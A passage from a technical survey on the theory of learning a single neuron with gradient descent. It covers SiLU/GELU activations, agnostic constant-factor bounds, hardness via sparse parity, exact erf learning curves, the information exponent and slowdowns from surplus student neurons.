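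Several popular activations decrease over part of their range. SiLU, also called Swish, is z/(1 + e^(−z)). As z decreases from 0, SiLU falls to about −0.28 at z = −1.28, then rises back towards 0. GELU, which many language models use, has a similar shape. For these activations, some terms in the inner-product identity can be negative. Suppose a SiLU student has pre-activation −3 on an input where the teacher has 1. The student's output is −0.14 and should be 0.73. Because the slope at −3 is negative, the gradient step moves the student's pre-activation further below the teacher's.

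Wu extends Yehudai and Shamir's inequality to such activations by subtracting a term for the worst possible negative contributions. If the result is positive, random starts near zero succeed with probability close to one half. Wu states that SiLU and GELU meet this condition with Gaussian inputs, but the constants in the inequality don't support this. For SiLU, the positive term is below 0.02 even with the most generous choices, and the subtracted term is about 0.11. The evidence for these activations comes from a separate analysis of Gaussian inputs.

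In that analysis, a student that starts at zero moves along the line through v, so only its position on that line matters. For SiLU, GELU and the other common activations that Wu plots, the loss decreases all the way from zero to the teacher. This fails if the activation is flat around z = 0, even if the activation never decreases. With σ(z) = max(0, z − 1), for example, the gradient at zero weights is zero, so the student never moves.

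For random starts, Wu keeps the student's weights at the same length as the teacher's, which simplifies the formulas but requires knowing that length. With Gaussian inputs, the loss then depends only on a = w·v, where both vectors have length 1. It equals f(1) − f(a), with

f(a) = c₁²a + c₂²a² + c₃²a³ + …

The number c₁ = E[zσ(z)], for a standard Gaussian z, measures the linear part of the activation, and the later coefficients measure its curved parts. Gradient flow increases a wherever f'(a) > 0. If c₁ is large enough compared with the even-numbered coefficients, f' is positive for all a between −1 and 1, and only a start exactly opposite the teacher fails. Wu checked numerically that SiLU and GELU meet this condition. Sigmoids such as tanh and erf meet it because they are odd functions, so their even-numbered coefficients are zero.

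Gradient descent can fail from about half of random starts when the activation has no linear part. Wu's example has c₂ = c₃ = 1 and no other components, so f(a) = a² + a³ and f'(a) = a(2 + 3a). In high dimensions a random start has a close to 0. If a is slightly positive, it grows to 1 and the student matches the teacher, but if a is slightly negative, it falls to −2/3, where the loss is 1.85 instead of 0. The activation sin(kz) has a linear part of k·e^(−k²/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for k = 10, so the slope near a = 0 almost vanishes, as in Shamir's theorem.

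Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) handles the dip in GELU and Swish by replacing the activation with 0 at negative pre-activations, which makes it non-decreasing. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions. It trains a ReLU neuron by plain SGD without fixing the length of the weights, so the method works even when the input variances and the teacher's length are unknown.

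## 2020 to 2025: labels that no neuron fits exactly

The guarantees for random starts assume a teacher that labels every input exactly. Frei and colleagues asked what gradient descent achieves when the labels can be anything, for example because people mislabelled some inputs or because the true relationship isn't a neuron at all. Even the best neuron then has a positive loss, OPT. The usual goal is an algorithm that, for some constant C and any small ε, finds weights with

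F(w) ≤ C · OPT + ε

If C = 1, the algorithm matches the best neuron. If C is larger, the student's loss may be several times that of the best neuron, but it is still close to zero whenever OPT is. Since there is no teacher, v denotes the weights of the best neuron.

### Within a constant factor of the best neuron

Frei and colleagues run plain gradient descent on the empirical squared loss, starting from zero weights. They assume that the labels are bounded, the inputs have length at most B, and v has length at most 1. The activation must have slope at most L everywhere and at least some γ > 0 for all pre-activations between −2B and 2B. The logistic function, tanh and erf meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't. There is no other assumption about the inputs. With high probability, one of the early steps then has weights with

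F(w) ≤ (12L³/γ³ + 2) · OPT + C₂/√n

where C₂ doesn't depend on the number of weights.

The proof follows the squared distance to v, as it does for exact labels. Write mᵢ for w·xᵢ − v·xᵢ. The inner product that decides whether a step brings the student closer to v now has two parts:

⟨∇F̂(w), w − v⟩ = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(v·xᵢ)) σ'(w·xᵢ) mᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(v·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ'(w·xᵢ) mᵢ

The first sum is the one from the 1995 theorem and is never negative. The second contains the best neuron's own errors and can have either sign. Both sums contain the factor σ'(w·xᵢ), so Frei and colleagues measure progress with an auxiliary loss that contains it too:

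H(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))² σ'(w·x)]

This loss compares the student with the best neuron rather than with the labels, and it gives little weight to inputs on which the student is saturated. Ĥ denotes its average over the training set.

Since the activation's slope is at least γ, the first sum is at least γ times the average of σ'(w·xᵢ)mᵢ². The inequality 2ab ≤ a²/γ + γb² shows that the second sum can cancel at most half of this, plus (L/γ)F̂(v). The outputs differ by at most L times the pre-activations, so what remains is

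⟨∇F̂(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (γ/L²) Ĥ(w) − (L/γ) F̂(v)

With very small steps, the student therefore approaches v as long as Ĥ(w) is above (L³/γ²)F̂(v). For steps of size up to γ/(8L³B²), the proof uses a threshold six times as high. While Ĥ(w) is above that threshold, each step reduces the squared distance to v by at least ηLF̂(v)/γ. (The paper gives this amount in two other forms, but its algebra leads to this one.) The squared distance starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so Ĥ falls below the threshold within γ/(ηLF̂(v)) steps. Until then the student stays within distance 1 of v, so its weight vector has length at most 2 and its pre-activations stay between −2B and 2B.

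Two more inequalities turn this into a bound on F. First, the same loss without the factor σ' is at most H/γ. Second, the student's loss on the real labels is at most 2H/γ + 2 OPT, because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². Together they give 2 · 6L³/γ³ + 2, the constant in the theorem.

### The size of the constant

For a logistic neuron and inputs of length at most 1, L is 0.25 and γ is σ'(2), or 0.105, so the constant is about 164. With labels between 0 and 1 the loss can't exceed ½, so the bound is informative only when OPT is below about 0.003, meaning the best neuron's typical error is below 0.08. Training starts from zero weights, where the student always outputs ½ and its loss is at most 1/8, so the theorem guarantees an improvement on the starting point only if OPT is below about 0.0008.

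Much of the constant comes from allowing for finite steps. Under gradient flow, the same argument gives a constant of 2L³/γ³ + 2, or about 29. With the largest allowed step size, 0.84, the student needs at most about 1/(2F̂(v)) steps, or 500 if the best neuron has a loss of 0.001.

The constant grows quickly with the length of the inputs. For inputs of length up to 2, γ is σ'(4) and the constant is about 34,000. Frei and colleagues therefore prefer a B that doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

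The sampling error also has large constants. For the logistic neuron with inputs of length 1 and 95% confidence, reducing this error to 0.01 with the proof's constants takes about 90 billion examples. Most of that number comes from a loose bound on how far the best neuron's empirical loss can be from OPT. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to squared errors between 0 and 1 would reduce it to about 150 million.

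### Coexisting with exponentially many minima

This theorem applies to the training sets with exponentially many local minima, because it allows any bounded labels. It is consistent with those minima because it concerns only the path of gradient descent from zero weights and guarantees only a loss within a multiple of OPT.

The earlier training set has Auer and colleagues' conflicting pair, the inputs 10 and 0.7, in each of fifty coordinates. Dividing the inputs by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 meets the theorem's assumptions and leaves every output the same. In each coordinate, the good minimum is then at about 0.13, the bad one at −15.7 and the barrier between them at −5.3. The best neuron's weight vector has length about 0.9. The loss has 2⁵⁰ minima, but gradient flow from zero raises every weight to about 0.13, so the student reaches the global minimum. The bad minima are all more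 than 15 units from v. This success doesn't follow from the theorem, because OPT is 0.016 here and 164 times that is more than ½.

Gradient descent from zero can also end at a spurious minimum. This happens with the ten copies of the input 1 with label 0.881 and the corrupted example with input 10 and label 0. At zero weight, the ten good examples push the weight up with a combined strength of 0.95, but the corrupted one pushes it down with a strength of 1.25. The weight decreases and stops at about −0.04, where the total squared error is 1.69. This is 1.69 times the lowest total, 1.00, which is reached at a weight of about 2. Between the two weights, the loss rises to about 1.87. The result is well within the theorem's bound, because after rescaling so that the best weight is 1, the inputs have length up to 20 and the theorem's constant is around 10⁵¹.

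### ReLU and zero-mean noise

For ReLU, Frei and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a multiple of √OPT plus a sampling error of order n^(−1/4). If OPT is 0.0001, √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times as large. The bound also requires the inputs to be spread over every plane, a condition Yehudai and Shamir introduced. The proof for sigmoids cancels the label errors against a term containing mᵢ², which it can convert into a difference in outputs and back. This conversion fails for ReLU because a neuron can output zero at two very different pre-activations. The ReLU proof instead bounds the errors' effect by their root mean square, which produces the square root. Frei and colleagues were unsure whether the loss of accuracy is real or comes from their analysis.

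If the labels come from a teacher plus zero-mean noise, the bound improves to OPT + ε, with about 1/ε² examples, for both sigmoids and ReLU. The errors in the second sum then average out instead of adding up to a fixed amount. The proof bounds this average as if the multipliers σ'(w·xᵢ) were fixed in advance, but they depend on the student's weights, which depend on the noise. Foster and colleagues' bound fills this gap for smooth activations because it covers the gradient at all weights at once.

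### Matching the best neuron takes too long

The NP-hardness results of 2002 leave open whether reaching OPT + ε for arbitrary labels is easy when the inputs are Gaussian. In *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019) showed that it isn't for ReLU, if a well-known problem called sparse parity with noise is as hard as it seems. Under that assumption, any algorithm that gets within ε of the best ReLU neuron needs time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))), so the exponent grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε).

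In that problem, each input is a list of d random signs. The label is the product of k of them, flipped with some fixed probability, and the task is to find which k signs matter. The fastest known algorithm for constant noise takes about d^(0.8k) time.

The proof converts this problem into learning a ReLU neuron:

1. Multiply each sign by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number. The inputs are now Gaussian and keep their signs. Change the labels from −1 and 1 to 0 and 1.
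2. Delete one coordinate and fit a ReLU neuron to the rest.
3. If the deleted sign was one of the k, the labels are now unrelated to the inputs. The best neuron has a mean squared error of ½ − 1/(4π), or about 0.42.
4. If it wasn't, a ReLU neuron that adds up the k relevant coordinates is slightly correlated with the labels, and its error is lower by an amount of order 2^(−ck) for some constant c.

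An algorithm accurate to within that amount can tell the two cases apart for each coordinate and so find all k. An accuracy of ε corresponds to k of order log(1/ε), which gives the exponent.

Goel and colleagues prove, without relying on an unproven assumption, that full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss can't reach the best ReLU neuron in polynomial time for all labels, even with Gaussian inputs. Full-batch gradient descent uses only averages over the input distribution, and they show that algorithms which obtain such averages to limited accuracy need a superpolynomial number of them. This argument doesn't cover SGD. According to *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, later work raised the required time to d^(poly(1/ε)), where the exponent grows as a power of 1/ε.

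Goel and colleagues also give a fast algorithm with a loss of order OPT^(2/3). It subtracts OPT^(1/3) from each label, keeps only the sign, finds a hyperplane that separates the positive and negative examples well, and uses the hyperplane's direction as the neuron's weights. They left open whether a constant multiple of OPT is possible for ReLU. In 2020 Diakonikolas, Goel and others achieved this for Gaussian and other log-concave inputs by minimizing the matching loss. They also got within a factor 1 + δ of OPT with a predictor that is not a single neuron, but the number of examples it needs grows roughly like d^(1/δ³), or d^8 for δ = ½.

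### Constant factors need assumptions

These positive results all restrict the inputs. In *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved that some restriction is necessary for every non-constant activation with a finite limit on at least one side, including sigmoids and ReLU. Without assumptions on the inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm based on such averages achieves C · OPT for any constant C, even if it may output a predictor that isn't a neuron. Under a standard assumption about random logical formulas, the same is true of all polynomial-time algorithms.

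The proof again uses a hidden parity, this time the product of K signs out of n. The product depends only on the sum of the K signs, which is nearly always much smaller than K in absolute value. A polynomial of fairly low degree in the signs, passed through the activation, can therefore reproduce the label on almost every input. Since a polynomial is a weighted sum of products of its variables, a single neuron can compute this function if we supply all those products as inputs, so OPT is tiny. With random labels, no predictor does well. An algorithm that always gets within a constant factor of OPT could therefore distinguish a hidden parity from random labels, which is known to require too many queries.

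This is compatible with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, which holds for every distribution of bounded inputs and has a constant that doesn't depend on d. In the hard cases the neuron has N inputs of size 1, and the absolute values of its weights can sum to order N. The largest possible pre-activation therefore grows with N, and for a sigmoid the constant 12L³/γ³ grows exponentially with it. The constant factor of 164 depends on the weights and inputs being short.

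### Long weight vectors and a small penalty

To allow long weight vectors, later work restricts the inputs instead. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that reaches a constant multiple of OPT for logistic neurons of any length. Their assumptions are:

- The inputs have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Their projection onto any plane has a density that is bounded below near the origin and falls off at least exponentially far from it. Gaussian and other log-concave inputs qualify.
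- The activation never decreases, its slope is at least some τ > 0 between −1 and 1, and its slope decays at least exponentially on both sides. The logistic function, tanh and erf qualify.

Minimizing the squared loss alone is not enough, because it can have a very bad local minimum even with Gaussian inputs and few wrong labels. One example uses the ramp function, which equals z for z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The best neuron has a single large weight, say 100, on the first input coordinate x₁, so its output is nearly the sign of x₁. The labels match this neuron's output except when x₁ is between −0.02 and 0.02, where they match the output of the neuron with weight −100.

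A student with weight −100 is at a local minimum. It fits the labels perfectly where |x₁| is below 0.01, and its slope is exactly zero where |x₁| is above 0.02, so no input contributes to the gradient, even though its output is completely wrong in the second region. The curvature is positive. The loss there is about 1.97 out of a possible 2, while the neuron with weight 100 has a loss of about 0.02. Only 1.6% of the inputs have changed labels, but they are the inputs on which this student isn't saturated.

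Such traps lie far from the origin. With Gaussian inputs, a student with long weights w is unsaturated only on a thin slab of inputs, whose probability is roughly 1/‖w‖. Wrong labels can do the most damage when they are concentrated there. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that if the student is far from the best neuron, the correct pull towards v is at least of order D/√‖w‖, where D measures the difference between the two weight vectors, shrunk to allow for saturation. The misleading pull from wrong labels is at most of order D√OPT. The correct pull is larger until ‖w‖ reaches the order of 1/OPT, so all bad stationary points are at least that far out. In the example, OPT is at most about 0.02 and the trap is at distance 100.

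Adding a penalty of (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss removes them, so every stationary point has a loss within a constant factor of OPT. Far from the origin, the squared loss can push the student outwards only weakly, so a coefficient ρ of order OPT³ is enough to overcome this push at distances of order 1/OPT. This coefficient barely changes the loss near the origin. There is always a nearly optimal neuron whose weight vector has length at most 1/OPT, even when the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and no best neuron exists. Gradient descent from zero finds a stationary point of the penalized loss with about d/OPT examples, which is close to the fewest possible.

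The factor doesn't depend on the number of weights or the length of the weight vector, but the proof gives it a very large value. It contains 1/κ¹⁰, where κ combines the constants for the inputs and the activation. For the logistic function with Gaussian inputs, κ is around 10⁻¹⁰, so the guaranteed factor is more than 10⁹⁰. The bound is therefore useful only as a theoretical result about how the loss scales with OPT.

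For ReLU and similar activations, whose slope is at least some positive constant at every positive pre-activation, no penalty is needed. Bad stationary points can exist, but only on the side of the origin opposite v. On v's side, the correct pull is at least proportional to ‖w − v‖², and the misleading pull is at most proportional to √OPT · ‖w − v‖. The student therefore approaches v until its distance is of order √OPT. The loss grows with the square of this distance, so the loss is then of order OPT. This removes the square root from the bound by Frei and colleagues but requires stronger assumptions on the inputs. The algorithm is gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero, with new examples at every step and very large labels cut off. *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* extends the analysis to ReLU neurons with a bias.

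### Returning to the matching loss

*Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* weakens the assumptions on the inputs by giving up the squared loss during training. The algorithm runs SGD with minibatches on the matching loss, which is convex, but its guarantee still concerns the squared loss. For ReLU neurons whose weights have bounded length, it reaches a constant multiple of OPT under two conditions:

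- Among the inputs whose pre-activation v·x is at least some fixed multiple of ‖v‖, there is variation in every direction.
- The probability that an input extends further than r in any given direction falls at least as fast as 1/r⁵.

The first condition concerns only the direction of the best neuron, so it allows discrete inputs, such as vectors of random signs, which the density conditions in earlier work exclude. The second condition allows heavy tails, but heavier tails require more examples. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε if the tail falls as 1/r⁶, in proportion to 1/√ε if it falls as 1/r⁸, and only as a power of log(1/ε) if it falls exponentially.

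The proof uses sharpness, meaning that the loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from its minimizer. If the labels were exactly σ(v·x), the matching loss would be sharp around v. With arbitrary labels it still is, except near v, where the squared loss is already within a constant factor of OPT. The noise in the minibatch gradients also shrinks as the student approaches v, so the student can converge geometrically until it is near v. For smooth, sharp losses in general, standard theory gives a sample size that grows like 1/ε.

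In 2025 Zarifis, Wang and two colleagues extended the constant-factor guarantee to every non-decreasing activation with bounded slope, for Gaussian inputs. Their method, a robust version of GLMtron, adds random noise to the inputs and reduces it during training. Later that year the same group removed the need to know the activation, using an update that isn't the gradient of any standard loss. Plain gradient descent on the unpenalized squared loss has constant-factor guarantees for sigmoids only when the weight and input vectors are short, and for ReLU-like activations when the inputs are well spread.

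## 2021 to 2026: whole learning curves, and a second neuron

The guarantees so far are inequalities, and their constants are often too pessimistic to predict how long training takes. But the loss has an exact formula when the activation is erf(z/√2) and the input coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Physicists used this formula in 1995 to compute whole learning curves. Recent papers extend their approach to finite samples and other activations, and study training with more than one neuron.

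### An exact formula for the loss

Write g(z) = erf(z/√2), which runs from −1 to 1. With Gaussian inputs, the pre-activations w·x and v·x are jointly Gaussian, so the loss depends only on Q = ‖w‖², R = w·v and T = ‖v‖². Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, give a formula for networks with any number of neurons. For one student neuron and one teacher neuron it becomes

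F = (1/π) [arcsin(Q/(1+Q)) + arcsin(T/(1+T)) − 2 arcsin(R/√((1+Q)(1+T)))]

The arcsines appear because g(z) is the average of sign(z + ξ) over a standard Gaussian ξ. The average of g(w·x)g(v·x) is therefore the average product of the signs of w·x + ξ₁ and v·x + ξ₂. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the average product of the signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Here ρ is R/√((1+Q)(1+T)). The averages of g(w·x)² and g(v·x)² follow in the same way, with correlations Q/(1+Q) and T/(1+T). Expanding the square in the loss and substituting these averages gives the formula.

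For a teacher of length 1, the loss takes these values:

| Student's weights | Loss |
|---|---|
| w = v | 0 |
| w = 0 | 1/6 |
| w = −v | 2/3 |
| very long, in the direction of v | 1/6 |
| very long, in the direction of −v | 7/6 |

A teacher of length 1 produces outputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. A student with zero weights always outputs 0, and a very long student in the direction of v outputs only −1 or 1, always with the correct sign. For both students, the size of the error is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they have the same loss. A very long student in the direction of −v always has the wrong sign, and its errors are between 1 and 2 in size.

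### The gradient far from the teacher

Differentiating the formula gives a gradient with two parts, one along the student's weights and one along the teacher's:

∇F(w) = A w − B v

B = 2/(π√D), where D = (1+Q)(1+T) − R²

A = (2/(π(1+Q))) · (1/√(1+2Q) + R/√D)

The averages in a companion paper, Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, lead to the same expressions. B is positive for every w, so the gradient can be zero only if w = cv for some number c. Substituting this into the gradient shows that c must be positive and satisfy (c² − 1)(Tc² + 1) = 0, so c = 1 and the teacher is the only stationary point.

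Yehudai and Shamir's symmetry argument already showed that, with such inputs, the angle between student and teacher never grows under gradient flow. The formula shows that this angle shrinks to zero, because −Aw only rescales the student's weights, while Bv always adds a positive multiple of v. A student that starts exactly opposite the teacher is the only exception, and it moves straight through the origin to v.

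Far from the teacher, the gradient is small but not exponentially small, as it would be with a single input. If the student has length r in the direction of v and T = 1, the slope of the loss is

(2/(π(1+r²))) · (r/√(1+2r²) − 1/√(2+r²))

which is close to 0.45/r² for large r. At r = 10 it is 0.0038. For a neuron with the single input 1 and the same activation, the slope at weight 10 would be about 5 × 10⁻²³.

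The difference comes from inputs that are nearly perpendicular to w. The student's pre-activation is Gaussian with standard deviation r, so it lies between −1 and 1 for a fraction of about 0.8/r of the inputs. These unsaturated inputs produce a gradient of order 1/r perpendicular to w, which turns the student towards the teacher. Their components along w are at most 1/r, so the gradient that shortens the student is only of order 1/r². A long student therefore turns in a time of order r² and shrinks in a time of order r³. Gradient flow takes about 960 time units to bring a student from 10v to 2v.

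A long teacher slows the end of training in a similar way. At w = v, the curvature of the loss is 2/(π√(1+2T)) perpendicular to v and 2/(π(1+2T)^(3/2)) along v. For a teacher of length 5, these are 0.089 and 0.0017, so the student's direction converges long before its length does.

### One example at a time

The physicists studied stochastic gradient descent in which every step uses a new example and has size η/d. Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, derived equations for one sigmoid neuron taught by another, and Saad and Solla extended the method to networks with any number of neurons. When d is large, the random effects of individual examples on Q and R average out. Both numbers then follow ordinary differential equations in α, the number of examples divided by d:

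dR/dα = η(BT − AR)

dQ/dα = 2η(BR − AQ) + η² E[(g(w·x) − g(v·x))² g'(w·x)²]

Without the last term, these are the equations of gradient flow. The last term comes from the randomness of single examples, each of which pushes the student in a direction mostly perpendicular to both w and v. This term lengthens the student in useless directions, and because it grows with η², it limits the step size.

We can compute the limit on η when the student is near a teacher of length 1. Let P be the squared length of the student's part perpendicular to v. The gradient reduces P at the rate 2η · 0.368P, where 0.368 is the average of g'(v·x)². The random pushes increase P at the rate η² · 0.181P, where 0.181 is the average of g'(v·x)⁴. The error along v adds another term, but that error always decays. The student therefore converges to the teacher only if η is below π√(5/3), or about 4.06. The loss eventually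 falls fastest when η is about 2.7, roughly halving with every d new examples. With 1,000 weights, reducing the loss a thousandfold at that stage takes about 10,000 examples.

These equations assume infinitely many weights and a new example at every step. Ordinary training reuses a finite data set, so the student's weights come to depend on the examples, and a calculation that treats each example as new is no longer justified.

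### Two numbers that track a finite sample

Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, showed that when there are many examples per weight, gradient descent on a finite sample stays close to the path it would take on the population loss with Gaussian inputs. For any smooth activation, two numbers per step determine that path.

The derivation uses Stein's lemma, an integration by parts. For a standard Gaussian x and a smooth function h, the average of x h(x) equals the average of the gradient ∇h(x). The population gradient has this form, with h(x) = (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))σ'(w·x). Differentiating h with respect to x gives one term along w and one along v, so again ∇F(w) = Aw − Bv, where now

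A = E[σ'(w·x)² + (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ''(w·x)]

B = E[σ'(w·x) σ'(v·x)]

A gradient step is then

w_(t+1) = (1 − ηA) w_t + ηB v

Each step multiplies the student's weight vector by 1 − ηA and adds a multiple of the teacher's. Han's formula for A is the same except for a noise term, which is zero if the noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs. The σ'' term comes from differentiating σ'(w·x). For the erf neuron, leaving it out would make every step along the line through v too long by a factor of 1 + Q.

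The student's weights stay in the plane containing their starting value and v, so we can follow Q and R instead of d separate weights. Suppose an erf student and teacher start at right angles, both with length 1. With step size 1, the first five steps reduce the angle from 90° to 69°, 46°, 27°, 15° and 8°, and the loss from 0.333 to 0.005.

On a sample of n examples, the actual weights differ from this path by order 1/√(n/d) or 1/√d, whichever is larger, times logarithmic factors. The 1/√d term appears only when the inputs aren't Gaussian. The path is the same for all inputs whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and no heavy tails, such as random signs. For a general non-convex problem, the bound may hold only for about log d steps, because small errors can grow exponentially. If the deterministic path converges and its initial search isn't too long, the bound holds for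 any practical number of training steps.

Han uses this to prove that gradient descent converges to the teacher from an arbitrary start, under these conditions:

- The activation has five derivatives that grow at most polynomially, and its slope has a positive lower bound on every bounded interval. The logistic function, tanh and erf qualify, but ReLU doesn't.
- The inputs are as above, and the teacher has length 1.
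- No single weight of the teacher or the starting student is much larger than 1/√d.
- The labels are the teacher's outputs plus noise that doesn't depend on the inputs and averages to nearly zero.
- The step size is small enough, and n/d is larger than some power of log n.

The distance to the teacher then shrinks geometrically until it reaches the sampling error. Mei and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict the path of gradient descent, but it covers random labels of 0 and 1, which Han's smoothness conditions exclude.

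The guaranteed rate is still very pessimistic. For a logistic student that starts at length 1, it depends on the squared slope of the activation at a pre-activation of 12, so the theorem guarantees only that the distance shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 10⁻¹¹η per step. The recursion gives a factor of about 1 − 0.024η near the teacher. The recursion is much more informative about convergence than the theorem, and it needs no training data, only the activation, the step size, the teacher's length and the starting angle.

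Han tested this on a logistic neuron with 300 weights, 10,000 examples and step size 0.5. Han ran the recursion as if the student started exactly at right angles to the teacher, and estimated its averages from 1,000 random draws. The predicted cosine of the angle between student and teacher closely matched the average over 100 training runs for Gaussian, random-sign and exponentially distributed inputs.

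If n/d stays bounded as n and d grow, the weights no longer follow a deterministic path. Chen and Shen's *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) describes this case with equations for the distribution of the weights rather than for two numbers. Their descent starts from an eigenvector computed from the data, which already points roughly towards the teacher.

### The information exponent

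A random student in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the teacher. The cosine a of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, so the student starts with almost no information about the teacher's direction. Whether this matters depends on the activation.

In Wu's formula for Gaussian inputs and weights of length 1, the loss falls when the sum f(a) = c₁²a + c₂²a² + c₃²a³ + … rises. The c's are the activation's coefficients in the Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, suitably scaled). *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) defines the information exponent as the index k of the first nonzero coefficient, excluding the constant one. The slope of f near a = 0 is proportional to a^(k−1), so at a = 1/√d the slope is of order 1 if k = 1, 1/√d if k = 2 and 1/d if k = 3.

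Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath showed in 2021 how this exponent determines the number of examples that SGD needs. According to Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, it is about d^(k−1) for k above 1, up to logarithmic factors, when every step uses a new example. A rough calculation explains the power:

1. One example moves the student sideways by about η√d in a random direction. Scaling the student back to length 1 then multiplies a by about 1 − η²d/2.
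2. The useful push on a is about η a^(k−1). It exceeds the loss from rescaling only if η is at most of order a^(k−2)/d.
3. With the largest such step size, a grows by about a^(2k−3)/d per step, so it takes about d · a^(4−2k) steps to double.
4. At a = 1/√d, this is d^(k−1).

For k = 1 the first doublings are quick, and the whole search takes a number of steps proportional to d. Ignoring constants, training 1,000 weights takes thousands of examples if the exponent is 1 and around a million if it is 3.

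Every sigmoid has exponent 1, because Stein's lemma gives c₁ = E[zσ(z)] = E[σ'(z)], which is positive for any increasing activation. For the erf neuron, c₁² is 1/π and the average of g(z)² is 1/3, so the linear part accounts for about 95% of the output's variance. A student perpendicular to the teacher therefore has a clear gradient toward it, and in the five-step example the loss fell most in the first step.

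Activations with exponent 2, such as z² in phase retrieval, have no linear part and behave differently. For phase retrieval, Han's recursion shows that full-batch gradient descent from a random start first takes about log d steps, each of which increases its overlap with the teacher by a constant factor. The signal is so weak during these steps that non-Gaussian inputs can disturb them. In Han's simulations with 3,000 examples and 50 weights, random-sign inputs gave nearly the same learning curve as Gaussian ones, but exponentially distributed inputs didn't. With 100 or 150 weights, neither type of input matched the Gaussian curve.

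The exponent describes how the number of examples grows with d and does not depend on the size of the coefficients. For instance, sin(10z) has exponent 1 even though its linear part is extremely small. The exponent also depends on the inputs. The cubic z³ has exponent 1 for standard Gaussian inputs, because E[z · z³] = 3. Rajaraman and Han study inputs of length 1 that the learner chooses. A random input of length 1 usually gives a pre-activation of only about 1/√d, where z³ is almost flat, so their version of SGD needs about d³ steps to find the teacher's direction.

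For exponents above 2, the best known algorithms need fewer examples than SGD, about d^(k/2) for Gaussian inputs, where k is a related exponent defined for learners that may transform the labels first. Joshi and colleagues trace the gap to the length of the input vector, which better algorithms use and plain SGD effectively does not. Little such improvement is possible for sigmoid neurons, because no method can find d unknown weights from far fewer than d noisy examples.

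### Surplus students slow the last stage

Engineers often train networks with more neurons than the task requires. Extra neurons removed the traps in Safran and Shamir's ReLU example, but they can also make training much slower. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) analyzes several ReLU students, whose outputs are summed, learning one ReLU teacher from Gaussian inputs. From small random weights, gradient descent still brings the loss to zero, but only at a rate of 1/t³, where t is the training time. With one student, the loss falls exponentially.

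Two students are enough to show the cause. They fit the teacher perfectly if they point in the same direction as v and their lengths add up to ‖v‖. Suppose their weights still add up to v, but they lean to opposite sides of it by a small angle θ. They then make errors only on inputs that activate one student but not the other. The fraction of such inputs and the size of the errors are both proportional to θ, so the loss is proportional to θ³. The gradient is proportional to θ², so θ shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. A single student that leans by θ makes errors of order θ on about half of all inputs, so its loss is proportional to θ² and θ shrinks exponentially.

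Near the teacher, a single ReLU student needs about 14 more time units to reduce its loss by a factor of a million, while with surplus students the same reduction takes a hundred times the total training time. Xu and Du prove that the 1/t³ rate is exact for gradient flow from typical small starts, and in their experiments the slowdown appeared whenever there was more than one student.

Sigmoids have the same problem. Xu and Du report that *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found a rate of about 1/t² in experiments with surplus erf student neurons. The same argument gives this rate if the network averages the outputs of two students. When they differ from v by small opposite vectors u and −u, their first-order errors cancel, leaving an error of order ‖u‖². The loss is then of order ‖u‖⁴ and the gradient of order ‖u‖³, so ‖u‖ shrinks like 1/√t and the loss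 like 1/t².

Extra students can help at the beginning of training. Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, trained 1, 3 or 10 students with the activation z² on one teacher with 10 weights, using 200 examples. The larger networks left the initial plateau sooner, even when each network used its best step size. With 10 students, the group can have a large overlap with the teacher while each student's overlap is still small. This matters for an activation with exponent 2, which has a long initial search. A sigmoid or ReLU student has exponent 1, so there is much less search to shorten.

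### Two teachers, and students that copy each other

When there are several teachers, each student has to find a different one. Saad and Solla followed three erf students learning three perpendicular teachers of length 1. All three students first moved to the same compromise, overlapping equally with every teacher, where the loss is about 0.020, compared with 0.5 for zero weights. This point isn't a local minimum, but the loss stays on a plateau until small differences between the students grow large enough for each to specialize. For a small step size η, the plateau lasts for a number of examples inversely proportional to η.

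The students are far from saturated on this plateau, with weight vectors of length about 0.45, so the delay comes from their symmetry.

Li and colleagues have analysed the smallest ReLU version completely. Two students learn two teachers of length 1 whose directions differ by at most 90°, all output weights are 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. They prove that every stationary point at which both students have nonzero weights is either a global minimum or a saddle. Gradient flow from very small weights first brings the students close to a saddle where both point halfway between the teachers. If the teachers are perpendicular, the loss at this saddle is 0.089, compared with 0.659 at zero weights. The students then separate, and from typical starts each converges to a different teacher.

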